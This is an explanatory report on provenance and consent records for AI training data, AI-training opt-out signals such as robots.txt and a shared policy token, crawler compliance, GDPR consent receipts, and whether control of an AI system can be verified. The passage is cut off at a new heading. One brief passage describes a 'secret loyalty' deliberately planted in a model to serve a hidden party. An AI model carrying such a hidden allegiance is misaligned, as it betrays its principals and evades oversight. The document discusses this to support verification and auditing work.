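# Provenance and Consent Records for AI Training Data and Instructions, and Whether Sovereignty over an AI System Can Be Verified

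## What is the difference between asserting and verifying who an AI system answers to?

An AI system answers to a person or organisation when it acts on their behalf and should follow their instructions. The companies, hospitals and governments that run such systems usually say who that is, and often add that they obtained the training data lawfully and have the system under control. Most of these statements are assertions, meaning that a listener has only the speaker's word for them. To verify one, somebody else (the *verifier*) has to check it against evidence that the speaker could not easily have invented. The verifier may be a regulator, an auditor, a court, or an online shop deciding whether to ship goods that an AI system has ordered.

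Most of these systems run on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*. A developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of text. A customer can *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller set of documents. Whoever deploys the model adds written instructions and may connect it to other software so that it can send messages or buy things. People then call it an *AI agent*.

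Two kinds of record document this history. A *provenance record* states where data, a model or an instruction came from and what people did to it on the way. C2PA, an industry coalition that writes standards for labelling photographs and other media, defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content". A *consent record* states who agreed to what use of which data, when, on what terms, and whether the agreement still stands. An organisation can have one without the other. It may know which clinic a letter came from but have no permission to train on it, or hold the patient's signed consent form but have lost track of where copies of the letter went.

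### Principals and authority

In law, a *principal* is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Under the standard American definition, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) quotes, the principal and the agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that control requires the principal to be able, throughout the relationship, to assess the agent's work, give it instructions and end the arrangement by revoking its authority.

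Software cannot legally agree to anything, and *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents under the common law. "Principal" is therefore a term borrowed from law when it is applied to AI. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the developer Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith use "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. They distinguish principals from third parties, whose interests count but who do not get to give orders.

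The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sovereignty* entry distinguishes authority from the mere power to make others do things. Authority is a right to command that rests on some mutually acknowledged source, such as a constitution or a body of law. Someone who steals an administrator's password controls an AI system but has no authority over it. *Legitimate authority* over a system is the recognised right, under law or an organisation's rules, to decide what it does.

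Outsiders often cannot see who holds that right, a problem the law has long dealt with. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gives the agent expressly or by implication, from ostensible authority, which arises when the principal's words or conduct lead a third party to believe that the agent has authority and the third party reasonably relies on that belief. Either can bind the principal. If courts applied the rule to AI agents, an organisation might have to pay for an order that nobody inside it had approved.

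The word "authority" also has a purely technical use, which causes confusion. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* assigns each instruction an "authority level", which determines which instruction the model should follow when two conflict. These levels rank messages but do not establish whether the person who typed a high-ranking message had any right to do so.

### Whose sovereignty?

The encyclopedia's core definition of sovereignty is "supreme authority within a territory". Over an AI system, sovereignty means final authority over what the system does, together with the practical ability to change, restrict or stop it without another party's permission. A party can have one without the other. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls the authority legal sovereignty and the ability operational sovereignty. In its example, an operator that owns its infrastructure outright but depends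 on outside providers to monitor it or carry out control actions has legal sovereignty but lacks operational sovereignty.

Writers on AI attribute sovereignty to several different holders, often without saying which. When they mean a state, they are usually discussing national infrastructure. *Sovereign AI* (2025) divides it into data, computing power, models and the norms that govern them. Few countries could have all of these at home, and *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) treats state sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed interdependence with foreign providers. A data centre on national soil is weaker evidence of domestic control than it looks. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works, Tran (2026) points out that a model hosted at home may still need chips, programming tools or updates from abroad.

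An organisation's sovereignty over a system it uses is a separate matter, often limited by a contract or a technical interface. Tran writes that leaving a cloud provider can involve rewriting applications for a different interface, moving large datasets, replacing the services that manage identity and monitoring, rebuilding fine-tuned models and retraining staff. An organisation in this position has the legal right to leave but may be unable to do so without interrupting its work. The difficulty is much the same whether the provider is foreign or domestic.

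Sovereignty can also mean the control that people or communities have over data about them. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) dates this use to 1998, when Indigenous nations in Canada asserted rights over their information against the federal government's claims of authority. A gain for national sovereignty would therefore have been a loss for theirs. Tran cites a review of 341 publications on data sovereignty, which found that meaningful control was the central idea but that the publications disagreed about who should have it and over what. Tran adds that formal consent may give people little influence over the models that developers later build.

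### The hospital's claim

Consider a public hospital that runs an AI assistant. The hospital licensed a general language model from an outside company, and its engineers fine-tuned the model on patient letters. The assistant drafts replies to patients and can order supplies. One morning it sends a wholesaler an order for 4,000 pairs of surgical gloves, and the hospital states that the system acts with the hospital's legitimate authority. For that to be true, all of the following have to hold:

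- The hospital had permission to train on the letters.
- The model really came from those letters and the licensed model, with nothing undisclosed added.
- The system now running is that model, with the instructions that the hospital approved.
- Somebody authorised this particular order.
- Whoever authorised it was entitled to.
- The record of all this is complete.
- The system serves no undisclosed party.

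Any of these can fail while the others hold. A patient may have withdrawn consent a week before training. The supplier may have replaced the model with a newer version overnight. A clerk with a €500 spending limit may have approved a €900 order, which would be genuine and traceable but unauthorised.

They also call for different sorts of evidence. Which files went into training, which program is running and who approved the gloves are facts about data and machines, which cryptography is good at verifying. Whether the patients' agreement covered AI training, and whether the clerk was entitled to approve the purchase, depend on law and on the hospital's own rules. Records can establish what people signed, but a court or a manager has to decide whether it was enough. The last two items on the list are negative claims, which are the hardest to verify because even a thousand genuine log entries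 don't rule out a deleted one. It is also hard to rule out a *secret loyalty*, a tendency that somebody deliberately planted in a model to serve their own interests, because it need not appear in any document.

Existing proposals cover parts of the list. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want a third party to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for the specific action. In one of their examples, a hospital's agent settles a patient's claim with an insurer's agent. If neither can check the other, an impostor can pose as the hospital and submit fraudulent claims. These checks would help the glove wholesaler a good deal, but not a patient who wants to know what happened to a letter.

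Ordinary documentation also does not prove which model is running. Developers commonly publish a *model card*, a short document describing a model's training data, intended use and test results. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, classify it as a disclosure because it gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one on the card. They also point out that the same weights can produce different outputs from the same input, so even a perfect check of what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do.

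### Five cryptographic tools

A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function computes a value of fixed length from a file of any size, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different value. The widely used function SHA-256 turns "hello" into a string of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one beginning 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. C2PA compares a file and its provenance record to two pieces of a unique puzzle that no longer fit together if either is altered.

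A *commitment* is a short value, usually a hash, that someone publishes in advance to bind themselves to data they are keeping private. Suppose the hospital publishes the hash of its list of training letters on 1 March. When an auditor asks for the list in September, the hospital provides it and the auditor recomputes the hash. If the hospital has removed a letter from the list since March, the two hashes will differ. When the data are easy to guess, such as a single "yes" or "no", anyone could hash each possibility and see which one matches, so the hospital adds a long random number to the data before hashing and reveals the number later.

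A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one secret and publishes the other, and anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this data. If the purchasing manager signs "spending limit €500" and someone changes it to "€5,000", the check fails. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists what others can verify: where the data came from, that nobody has altered it, and that the signer cannot credibly disown it. On the last point, NIST refers to the "entity in possession of the private key", which could be a thief who has copied the manager's key and can produce signatures that pass every check.

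A *trusted timestamp* shows that something existed by a certain date. The hospital sends the hash of its consent register to a timestamping service, which adds the date and time and signs the result. If the stamp is dated 1 March, the hospital cannot add a backdated form to that register in April. The register could still be older than the stamp, or have been wrong from the start. News photography already combines these tools. Canon (2026) sells news organisations a system that issues certificates to cameras, applies trusted timestamps and checks an image's history from the moment of capture.

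A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. In a well-known illustration, a colour-blind friend doubts that two balls, one red and one green but otherwise identical, are different. The friend holds them behind their back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether they moved. Someone who sees the colours always answers correctly, while someone who is bluffing has a one in two chance each time and about a one in a million chance of guessing right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers, the friend is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which one is red. With the same kind of method, the hospital could in principle prove that every letter in its committed training list has a matching entry in the consent register, without showing anybody a letter or a name.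 The proof would not show that the entries are genuine, because the statement about the match would still be true if a clerk had invented half of them.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the statement is true. This limit applies to every tool above.

*Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025) specifies a signed digital counterpart to documents such as driving licences, and warns that "Verifiability of a credential does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein." *Verification* establishes that a credential is an authentic and current statement of its issuer. *Validation* comes afterwards, when the verifier decides by its own rules whether to rely on that issuer for that claim. The glove wholesaler can verify in milliseconds that the hospital's key signed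 the order, but whether to take the hospital's word about its clerk's spending limit is a business decision.

In late August 2025, Nikon released software that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had used a flaw in the multiple-exposure mode to make the camera sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. The signature was valid, even though the scene had never been in front of a lens. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. *Revocation* means withdrawing a permission or credential before it expires. It had little immediate effect because the available checking tools did not look for revoked certificates by default, so Horshack's images continued to pass until somebody switched that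 check on.

The cryptography worked, but the statement was false because of something that happened before it was signed. The hospital's case has the same weak point, when someone types "consent given" into the register.

### From assertion to proof

Evidence for a claim like the hospital's comes in several grades, and for each it helps to ask whom the verifier still has to trust.

| Evidence | In the hospital's case | Whom the verifier must still trust |
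|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A web page states that patients consented | The hospital, for everything |
| Signed declaration | The data protection officer signs that statement | The hospital, for its truth; whoever guards the key |
| Independent audit | An outside firm compares a sample of letters with consent forms | The auditor; the hospital, for whatever the auditor did not examine |
| Cryptographic or hardware evidence | The hospital committed to its training list in advance, and a chip reports which software is running | The chip's maker, the authors of the checking software, whoever entered the original data |

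Signing a declaration that patients consented ties it to a named person who cannot later deny having made it. This matters if the case reaches a court and may make that person more careful before signing, but the signature adds no evidence that the patients consented.

Audits vary far more than the single row shows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for audits of the companies that build the most capable models. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months, largely trusts the company's statements, and would miss any intentional concealment. The next level takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly, such as samples of training logs and interviews with staff. The auditor still assumes that the samples are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A third-level audit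 runs for years with access to everything, and rests on the assumption that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

Only the highest level is meant to withstand a rich and determined cheat. It uses tamper-evident logs and *remote attestation*, a statement signed by hardware about which software is running on a distant machine. Even this level relies heavily on people, because Brundage and colleagues include unannounced inspections, several independent audit teams and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026 they judged this level infeasible and the one below it very difficult. They thought heavy investment might make the lower one possible in early 2027 and the highest in late 2027. Their rough cost estimates range from $300,000–$600,000 for the lightest audit to several million dollars a year for the top two levels. Few hospitals could afford that,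 so most would probably have to rely on audits of their suppliers and cheaper checks of their own records.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a compatible view by studying treaties between states. They argue that all verification tools are imperfect and that verifiers often have to combine them so that one covers another's weakness. They think rules about the computations inside data centres cannot be verified now, but probably could be after five years of serious effort. If that effort succeeded, the glove wholesaler could rely on a chip maker, instead of the hospital's IT department, to confirm that the approved model was running. The wholesaler would still need the hospital's rulebook to find out whether the clerk was allowed to spend €900.

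## How do websites and authors say whether their work may be used for AI training?

The hospital's supplier almost certainly trained its general language model on text from the public web without asking each website's owner. Owners who object can publish a *preference signal*, a machine-readable statement of whether others may use the content for a purpose such as AI training. The signal doesn't block access, so it works only if a developer looks for it and chooses to comply.

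### What robots.txt records

Most preference signals build on robots.txt, a plain text file that a website's operator places at the top level of the site for *crawlers*, the programs that fetch web pages automatically. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a formal version in September 2022 as RFC 9309. A short file might read:

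```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/public/
```

Each block is a *group*. A crawler that follows the standard uses the group bearing its own name, or the group marked with an asterisk if no group names it. GPTBot, one of OpenAI's crawlers, should therefore fetch nothing from this site. Other crawlers should stay out of /drafts/ but may fetch /drafts/public/essay.html, because the rule with the longer path applies when two rules match. If no rule matches, or the site has no such file, the crawler may fetch the page. RFC 9309 says that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", and a server will normally deliver a page to a crawler that ignores them.

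This makes a poor record of permission because the rules cover fetching, and a company can put the same fetched page into a search index, a training set or both. Some companies addressed this by inventing names that stand for a use. *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026) describes one such name, which lets site owners refuse both the training of Google's Gemini models on their pages and *grounding*, which means supplying web pages to a model while it answers a question. Other companies chose different names, and site owners had to keep track of them all.

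The robots.txt file also comes from the server's operator, who may not hold the rights to the work hosted there. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 professional artists for *Somesite I Used To Crawl* and found that most had never heard of robots.txt. Many artists' sites are on hosting platforms that don't let them edit the file. An operator can also overwrite it at any time, so if an owner and a developer later disagree about what it contained on the day of the crawl, they will need an archived copy, which may not exist.

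### The shared token of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a proposal to the IETF for a single name that every AI company could recognise. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces Kelley's example:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

A site that publishes this group refuses AI training on everything except its press kit, where it states a preference in favour of training. The first line names a use where robots.txt normally names a crawler, and Kelley calls such a name a *policy token*. The rest is ordinary robots.txt. Kessler (2026) says in *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* that the token starts with a double underscore because some existing software matches crawler names loosely, and the odd prefix makes an accidental match unlikely.

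Four companies announced support on the same day, with different timetables.

| Company | Start date given | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Adds a separate preference for grounding; stops reading two older tags as AI signals on 1 March 2027 |
| Google | Early 2027 | Treats the shared refusal as a refusal of Google-Extended too, unless the site mentions Google-Extended itself |
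| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Keeps its existing crawler controls |
| Anthropic | None, though work has begun | Nothing announced |

In *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*, OpenAI calls the effort voluntary and urges other providers to join. Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* that Meta had not committed to the effort by 10 November.

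The same three lines will have different consequences at different companies. At Google, a publisher who uses the token to refuse training will by default also disappear from grounded answers in Gemini, according to the company's announcement, quoted at length in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026). *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026) reports that Google's crawler documentation offers no way to refuse training and still appear in those answers. At Microsoft, a publisher can keep articles out of training and still let the Copilot assistant cite them.

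The token also leaves two gaps that a site owner could easily overlook. A group marked with an asterisk never counts as a match for it, so under Kelley's rules, a site that has blocked every crawler for years has expressed no preference about training. That makes little difference while crawlers obey the block, but it matters if a developer gets the pages from somebody else. Sasson points out that training crawlers will still visit a site that publishes only the new group, because the group concerns what happens to a page after it is fetched.

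A recorded refusal can stop working when a company changes its system, as Microsoft's case shows. In 2023 Microsoft's *Announcing new options for webmasters to control usage of their content* explained that pages carrying neither of two tags, NoCache and NoArchive, might be used for training, so owners who objected added a tag. From 1 March 2027 Microsoft will no longer read either tag as an AI preference. Once it detects a new-style preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the old tags across the whole site. An owner who converts ten pages out of a thousand would lose the old protection on the other 990. Microsoft offers a temporary grounding preference to sites that still use the old tags. Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*, reports that this option opens on 15 December 2026 and expires on 30 September 2027.

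### Why the IETF has not agreed on a standard

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF. On its page for Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, the IETF describes the draft as "not endorsed by the IETF" and without formal standing. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, notes that people submit more than 1,000 such individual drafts a year, but thinks adoption by the four largest search and AI providers could make this one a de facto standard.

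The IETF had set up its AI Preferences working group nearly two years earlier. The group has adopted two drafts. One is a vocabulary that defines the uses an owner can allow or refuse, and the other is an "attachment" draft that specifies how to connect those choices to content. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) defines AI model training as "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of an AI model" that generates synthetic content. Kelley's token borrows the working group's definition, which doesn't cover showing a page to a finished model so that it can answer a question.

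The vocabulary's other category, search, covers applications whose main purpose is to direct people to the original. To qualify, an application must link to the original and not summarize it. An owner who allows search also allows the training of models that serve only the search application. Each category is "allowed", "disallowed" or, if the owner has stated nothing, "unknown". Keller and Thomson let the recipient decide how to treat "unknown".

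*AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2025) proposed the line `Content-Usage: train-ai=n` for stating a preference against AI training. A server can send the line with an individual file or include it in robots.txt. Using it in robots.txt requires a new kind of rule, which older crawler software doesn't recognise. Kelley's version uses the existing robots.txt grammar. Cooper considers this its main advantage, since many crawlers already in use could read it sooner. Their operators would still have to program them to act on it.

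Training itself has caused less disagreement than the question of what publishers should be able to refuse now that search engines write answers. Version 02 of the IETF vocabulary had five categories, including one called "AI Use". The next version dropped "AI Use", and the August 2026 draft has only two categories. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), an AI-generated account of a meeting in March, a formal call for agreement had failed, and so had a proposal about AI output once it was examined closely. Participants worried that a search engine could make consent to training a condition of being listed, which few publishers could refuse. They also struggled to define search now that AI is part of it.

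Cooper reports that by autumn the group had mostly agreed on a provisional definition of search but was still arguing about grounding and other uses after training. The August draft still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus. Kelley's proposal avoids this dispute by covering only training. Cooper finds the omission of search striking, because two of the companies behind the token represent almost the entire web search market and could have made it simple to declare "search: yes; AI training: no".

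Some opponents want fewer restrictions. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble (2026) argues in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* that automated access to public information is a central benefit of an open internet because people use it to find, preserve and analyse what is online.

### A photograph that moves

Suppose a photographer publishes a picture on a gallery site whose robots.txt contains Kelley's group with `Disallow: /`. A fan copies the picture to a blog whose robots.txt doesn't mention training. An AI company's crawler, which honours the token, visits the blog, finds no preference and collects the picture. Nobody has broken a rule of the protocol, but the company trains on the picture against the photographer's wishes.

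Under the vocabulary draft, when statements conflict, a use is disallowed if any of them disallows it. This rule would protect the photographer only if the company knew about the gallery's statement and recognised the two files as the same picture. A company whose crawler had seen only the blog could do neither. Keller and Thomson also caution that a preference in robots.txt shows only that it came from a server. If the blogger had explicitly allowed training, the company could not tell from robots.txt that the blogger had no right to do so.

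Other signals attach to the work itself. C2PA's standard for Content Credentials binds a signed provenance record to a media file. Early versions included a "training and data mining" assertion, which a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now maintains. It lets a creator mark each of four uses (data mining, AI training, generative AI training and AI inference) as allowed, not allowed or constrained. The photographer's refusal would then stay inside the file when it is copied to the blog. The refusal would be lost if the blog's software strips embedded data from uploads, as many platforms do, or if the fan takes a screenshot. The fan could also sign a new record that allows training, and the new signature would be valid.

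Two other systems record permissions mostly by web location. The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), from a community group at the web standards body W3C, lets a site set `tdm-reservation` to 1 to show that the rights holder reserves the rights to text and data mining, and add a link to licensing terms. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of publishers and technology companies launched in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, including any price, so that developers have a way to pay for the content.

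| Signal | Where it is | After the copy to the blog |
|---|---|---|
| Kelley's token | The gallery's robots.txt | The blog's file applies instead |
| TDMRep | Usually the gallery's server or page; also possible inside some document formats | Lost for a copied photograph |
| RSL | Usually a licence file linked from the gallery's robots.txt | Lost unless the terms are embedded in the file |
| Training and data mining assertion | Inside the photograph's signed record | Survives an intact copy, but not stripping or a screenshot |

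A register might catch the cases that all of these miss. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* describes a study, then nearly finished, of a register of refusals that would identify works by digital fingerprints of their content. Such a fingerprint is computed from what the picture looks like, so it stays similar when the photograph is resized, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely. A developer could therefore check the blog's copy against the register. The matching sometimes makes mistakes, and somebody would have to check that people own the works they register.

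### Legal weight in the European Union

In the EU, a refusal can change what the law permits. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 4(3) this exception doesn't apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. A developer then needs permission. (A separate exception lets research organisations mine works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out of it.)

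If a website or author states no preference about AI training, the IETF vocabulary treats the preference as unknown, whereas the exception under Article 4 still applies. Even when copyright has not been reserved, the use of personal data raises separate questions of consent under privacy law.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice commit, under Measure 1.3, to using crawlers that follow robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be technically feasible for both AI providers and rights holders. They also commit to complying with other suitable protocols that standards bodies have adopted or that an EU-level process has identified. Google argues that the October token is consistent with the Code. But the IETF hasn't endorsed the token,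 so the clause about later versions of robots.txt doesn't clearly oblige signatories to honour it. A court could still decide that a widely recognised token is an "appropriate manner" of reserving rights under the directive.

The European Commission's consultation on which other protocols to recognise closed on 23 January 2026. In its reply to a parliamentary resolution adopted in March 2026, the Commission was still "facilitating a process" to agree on them, so developers had no settled list to implement. The Commission also left the meaning of Article 4(3) to the EU's Court of Justice. The key case is C-250/25, in which a Hungarian publisher sued Google over its chatbot's use of press content. It was still pending when the Commission replied.

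The UK has imposed a stricter rule on Google. Under a code of conduct announced in June 2026, the company may fine-tune AI models on publishers' content only with their consent, according to The Decoder's *Google lets sites opt out of AI search results*, so a publisher who does nothing is treated as having refused.

### Do crawlers comply?

Refusals quickly became common. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply widely used training datasets. Within about a year, robots.txt rules had put off limits at least 5% of all the text in C4, a large public dataset taken from a 2019 crawl, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. The sites' terms of service restricted 45% of C4. Terms and robots.txt files often disagreed, so a developer trying to comply could find conflicting instructions for the same site. The study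 measured what owners asked for, not whether companies complied.

Kim and colleagues tested that in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025). They changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots in 40 days of server logs. Bots complied less often with stricter rules, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. Changing the rules and observing the response gives better evidence than simply counting visits. But the study covers only one institution and provides little evidence about scrapers that disguise themselves as ordinary readers.

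TollBit estimated that about 13% of AI bot requests ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% at the end of 2024. TollBit sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem. Some of the requests come from assistants fetching a page because a user asked for it, which several AI companies don't regard as crawling.

More recently, the analytics firm ScalePost tracked more than 50 publisher properties for 30 days and recorded about a billion requests from crawlers run by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Abu-Fadel reports that only 0.15% of these requests were for robots.txt. The crawlers could have obeyed the file despite this low share, because they don't need to read it before every page. RFC 9309 allows a crawler to keep a copy and advises against using it for more than 24 hours. A crawler that reads the file each morning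 and then fetches 10,000 permitted pages has complied fully, even though only about 0.01% of its requests are for robots.txt.

The 0.15% share of a billion requests is 1.5 million requests for robots.txt. If each of the four companies had checked each of 50 sites once a day, the total would have been 6,000. The real number is about 250 times that, no doubt partly because each company runs several crawlers on many machines and a publisher may have several web addresses. To measure disobedience, ScalePost would have had to count each crawler's requests for pages that the rules closed to it. Even that count would not measure compliance with the October token, because a company would violate the token inside its own data centre, after fetching the page as the rules allow.

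### Signed crawlers and licence receipts

All of these studies depend on knowing whose crawler made a request. Normally a crawler identifies itself with a line of text, and anyone can write a scraper that calls itself GPTBot. *Web Bot Auth*, another proposal under development at the IETF, replaces the name with a digital signature. The operator publishes a public key on its own website, the crawler signs each request, and the site checks the signature. A site can then admit crawlers it has a contract with and turn away impostors. The signature doesn't show what the operator will do with the page, and a scraper can stay anonymous by not signing.

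Aegon, a proposed system for licensed access, would also create receipts that an auditor could inspect. Suppose a news site sells an AI company the right to use 200 articles for answering questions but not for training. With a receipt for each access, the site could show which articles the company obtained and on what terms. Aegon is a design that has not yet been fully evaluated. A receipt also covers only the access it records, so if the company trains on one of the articles anyway, or buys a pirated copy of another, the receipts will not show it.

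### Objections to opting out

Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition that works on standards for publishers, objects that Kelley's draft treats training as permitted unless the owner refuses. Kelley says that a file without the token expresses no preference, and the IETF vocabulary likewise does not specify how to treat a missing preference. This answers Springer's objection in principle, but a developer that wants data has little reason to treat "unknown" as a refusal, and in the EU, Article 4 supports treating silence as permission. The burden of refusing therefore falls on owners, including artists who have never heard of robots.txt.

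Springer also says that companies backing a draft together before the IETF has reviewed it is "the antithesis" of the standards process. The companies can reply that two years of discussion had produced no finished standard, and that publishers had been asking for a simpler control. Competition law may complicate matters further. Nottingham (2026) raised the subject on the working group's mailing list on 25 November, in *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*.

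Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that represents online publishers, calls the token "window dressing" because the four companies have not promised to stop buying material from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

 

The token covers how content is used, regardless of how a developer obtained it, so a company could check the robots.txt of each page's original site before training on purchased data. Bannister still sees some value in the token, calling it "one other arrow to put in your quiver".

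The hardest objection to answer is that owners cannot check whether their refusals are respected. A website's logs show who fetched a page, but not whether it was used for training. EU law now requires summaries of training data, which list the most heavily scraped domains but don't show whether the developer respected a particular refusal.

The Apertus project applied sites' AI opt-outs retroactively, which goes further than the companies have promised to. Apertus is a family of open language models that the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Much of its training text came from web crawls dating back to 2013, when hardly any site had a rule about AI. The team collected sites' robots.txt files as they stood in January 2025 and, if a site blocked AI crawlers, removed its pages from the older crawls too. This removed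 about 8% of the English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

In related experiments, Fan and colleagues (2025) found that leaving out sites that had opted out made almost no difference to a model's general knowledge, although performance fell in specialised fields such as biomedicine when major publishers were excluded. The Apertus team also published its data-preparation code, so outsiders can examine how it applied the refusals. But the team filtered by website, so the photographer's picture would have stayed in the training data if the only copy in the crawl was on the blog.

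## How is the consent of individuals and communities recorded, and what happens when it is withdrawn?

Consent requires agreement. A website that publishes no refusal has stated no preference, though developers often treat its silence as permission. The hospital's patients never put their letters on the public web, and the letters contain diagnoses, home addresses and remarks about relatives. Whether the hospital may train on the letters depends mainly on privacy law.

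### Consent and legitimate interests

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, must be able to demonstrate that the person consented. People may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

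Consent is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Companies that train general models often rely on another, *legitimate interests*. The company must have a lawful interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh its own. Those people can object, but the company may start without asking them. Consent would be impractical because a web crawl contains details about millions of people whom the developer cannot contact, and any who did consent could withdraw it soon after training.

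The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that legitimate interests can justify training if the developer passes all three tests in the particular case. The French regulator, CNIL, published guidance to the same effect in June 2025 and expects developers to leave out sites whose robots.txt files disallow scraping. In May 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on the public posts of adult users, who could object.

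On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on a wider reform in *Digital rulebook* (2026). *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that a new GDPR article would expressly let developers rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. Many already do, but whether the law allows it has been disputed. The privacy group noyb calls the change "digital expropriation" in *AI* (2026). The reform is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027.

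The hospital has fewer legal grounds to choose from than Meta. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, and health data need a further justification, such as explicit consent. National law might provide another ground, but suppose the hospital decides to ask its patients for consent.

### What a consent record contains

In 2018 the Kantara Initiative, an industry group, published a format for a *consent receipt*, which gives people their own copy of what they agreed to. Lizar and Turner (2018), in *Consent Receipt Specification*, require it to be readable by humans, to link to the privacy notice, and to describe the data and the purposes. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC built on this format in *Privacy technologies* (2023), known by its number, TS 27560. It covers both the organisation's record and the person's receipt. (TS 27560 calls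 the person described in the data the "PII principal", which has nothing to do with the principal whose instructions an AI system follows.)

For a patient whose letters the hospital wants to use, a simplified record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record number and format version | 8c1f-22, hospital format 2.1 |
| Person | Pseudonym P-4471 |
| Parties | The hospital (controller); the cloud company that hosts the training |
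| Data | Cardiology letters, 2023–2025; health data |
| Purpose | Fine-tuning the assistant that drafts replies to patients |
| Legal ground | Explicit consent |
| Notice shown | Training notice, version 3, in English, on a clinic tablet |
| Storage | Servers in Ireland; training copy deleted after 12 months |
| Duration of consent | Two years |
| How to withdraw | Patient website, telephone or front desk |
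| Events | Consent given 12 January 2026, 10:42; withdrawn 4 May 2026, 18:05 |

The organisation has to keep the version of the notice that the person saw, along with when and how it was presented, because a link to the current web page would stop showing that version once the page was edited. Surprisingly, the legal ground is an optional field. If one record covers several purposes, an event in it applies to all of them, so a hospital that put appointment reminders and AI training in the same record could not properly record that a patient wanted to stop only one of them.

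The only fields a receipt must contain are an identifier and a format version, according to *Implementing ISO/IEC TS 27560:2023 Consent Records and Receipts for GDPR and DGA* (Pandit, Lindquist and Krog, 2024), which nevertheless recommends copying the whole record into the receipt. A full copy is much more useful to the patient, who could show it to a regulator even if the hospital had lost the original.

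ISO made the 2023 text free to download in 2025, according to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC TS 27560*. A revision, which had reached its second committee draft by June 2026, would make the text a full international standard and extend it to records of personal data processing in general.

### What a signature on the record proves

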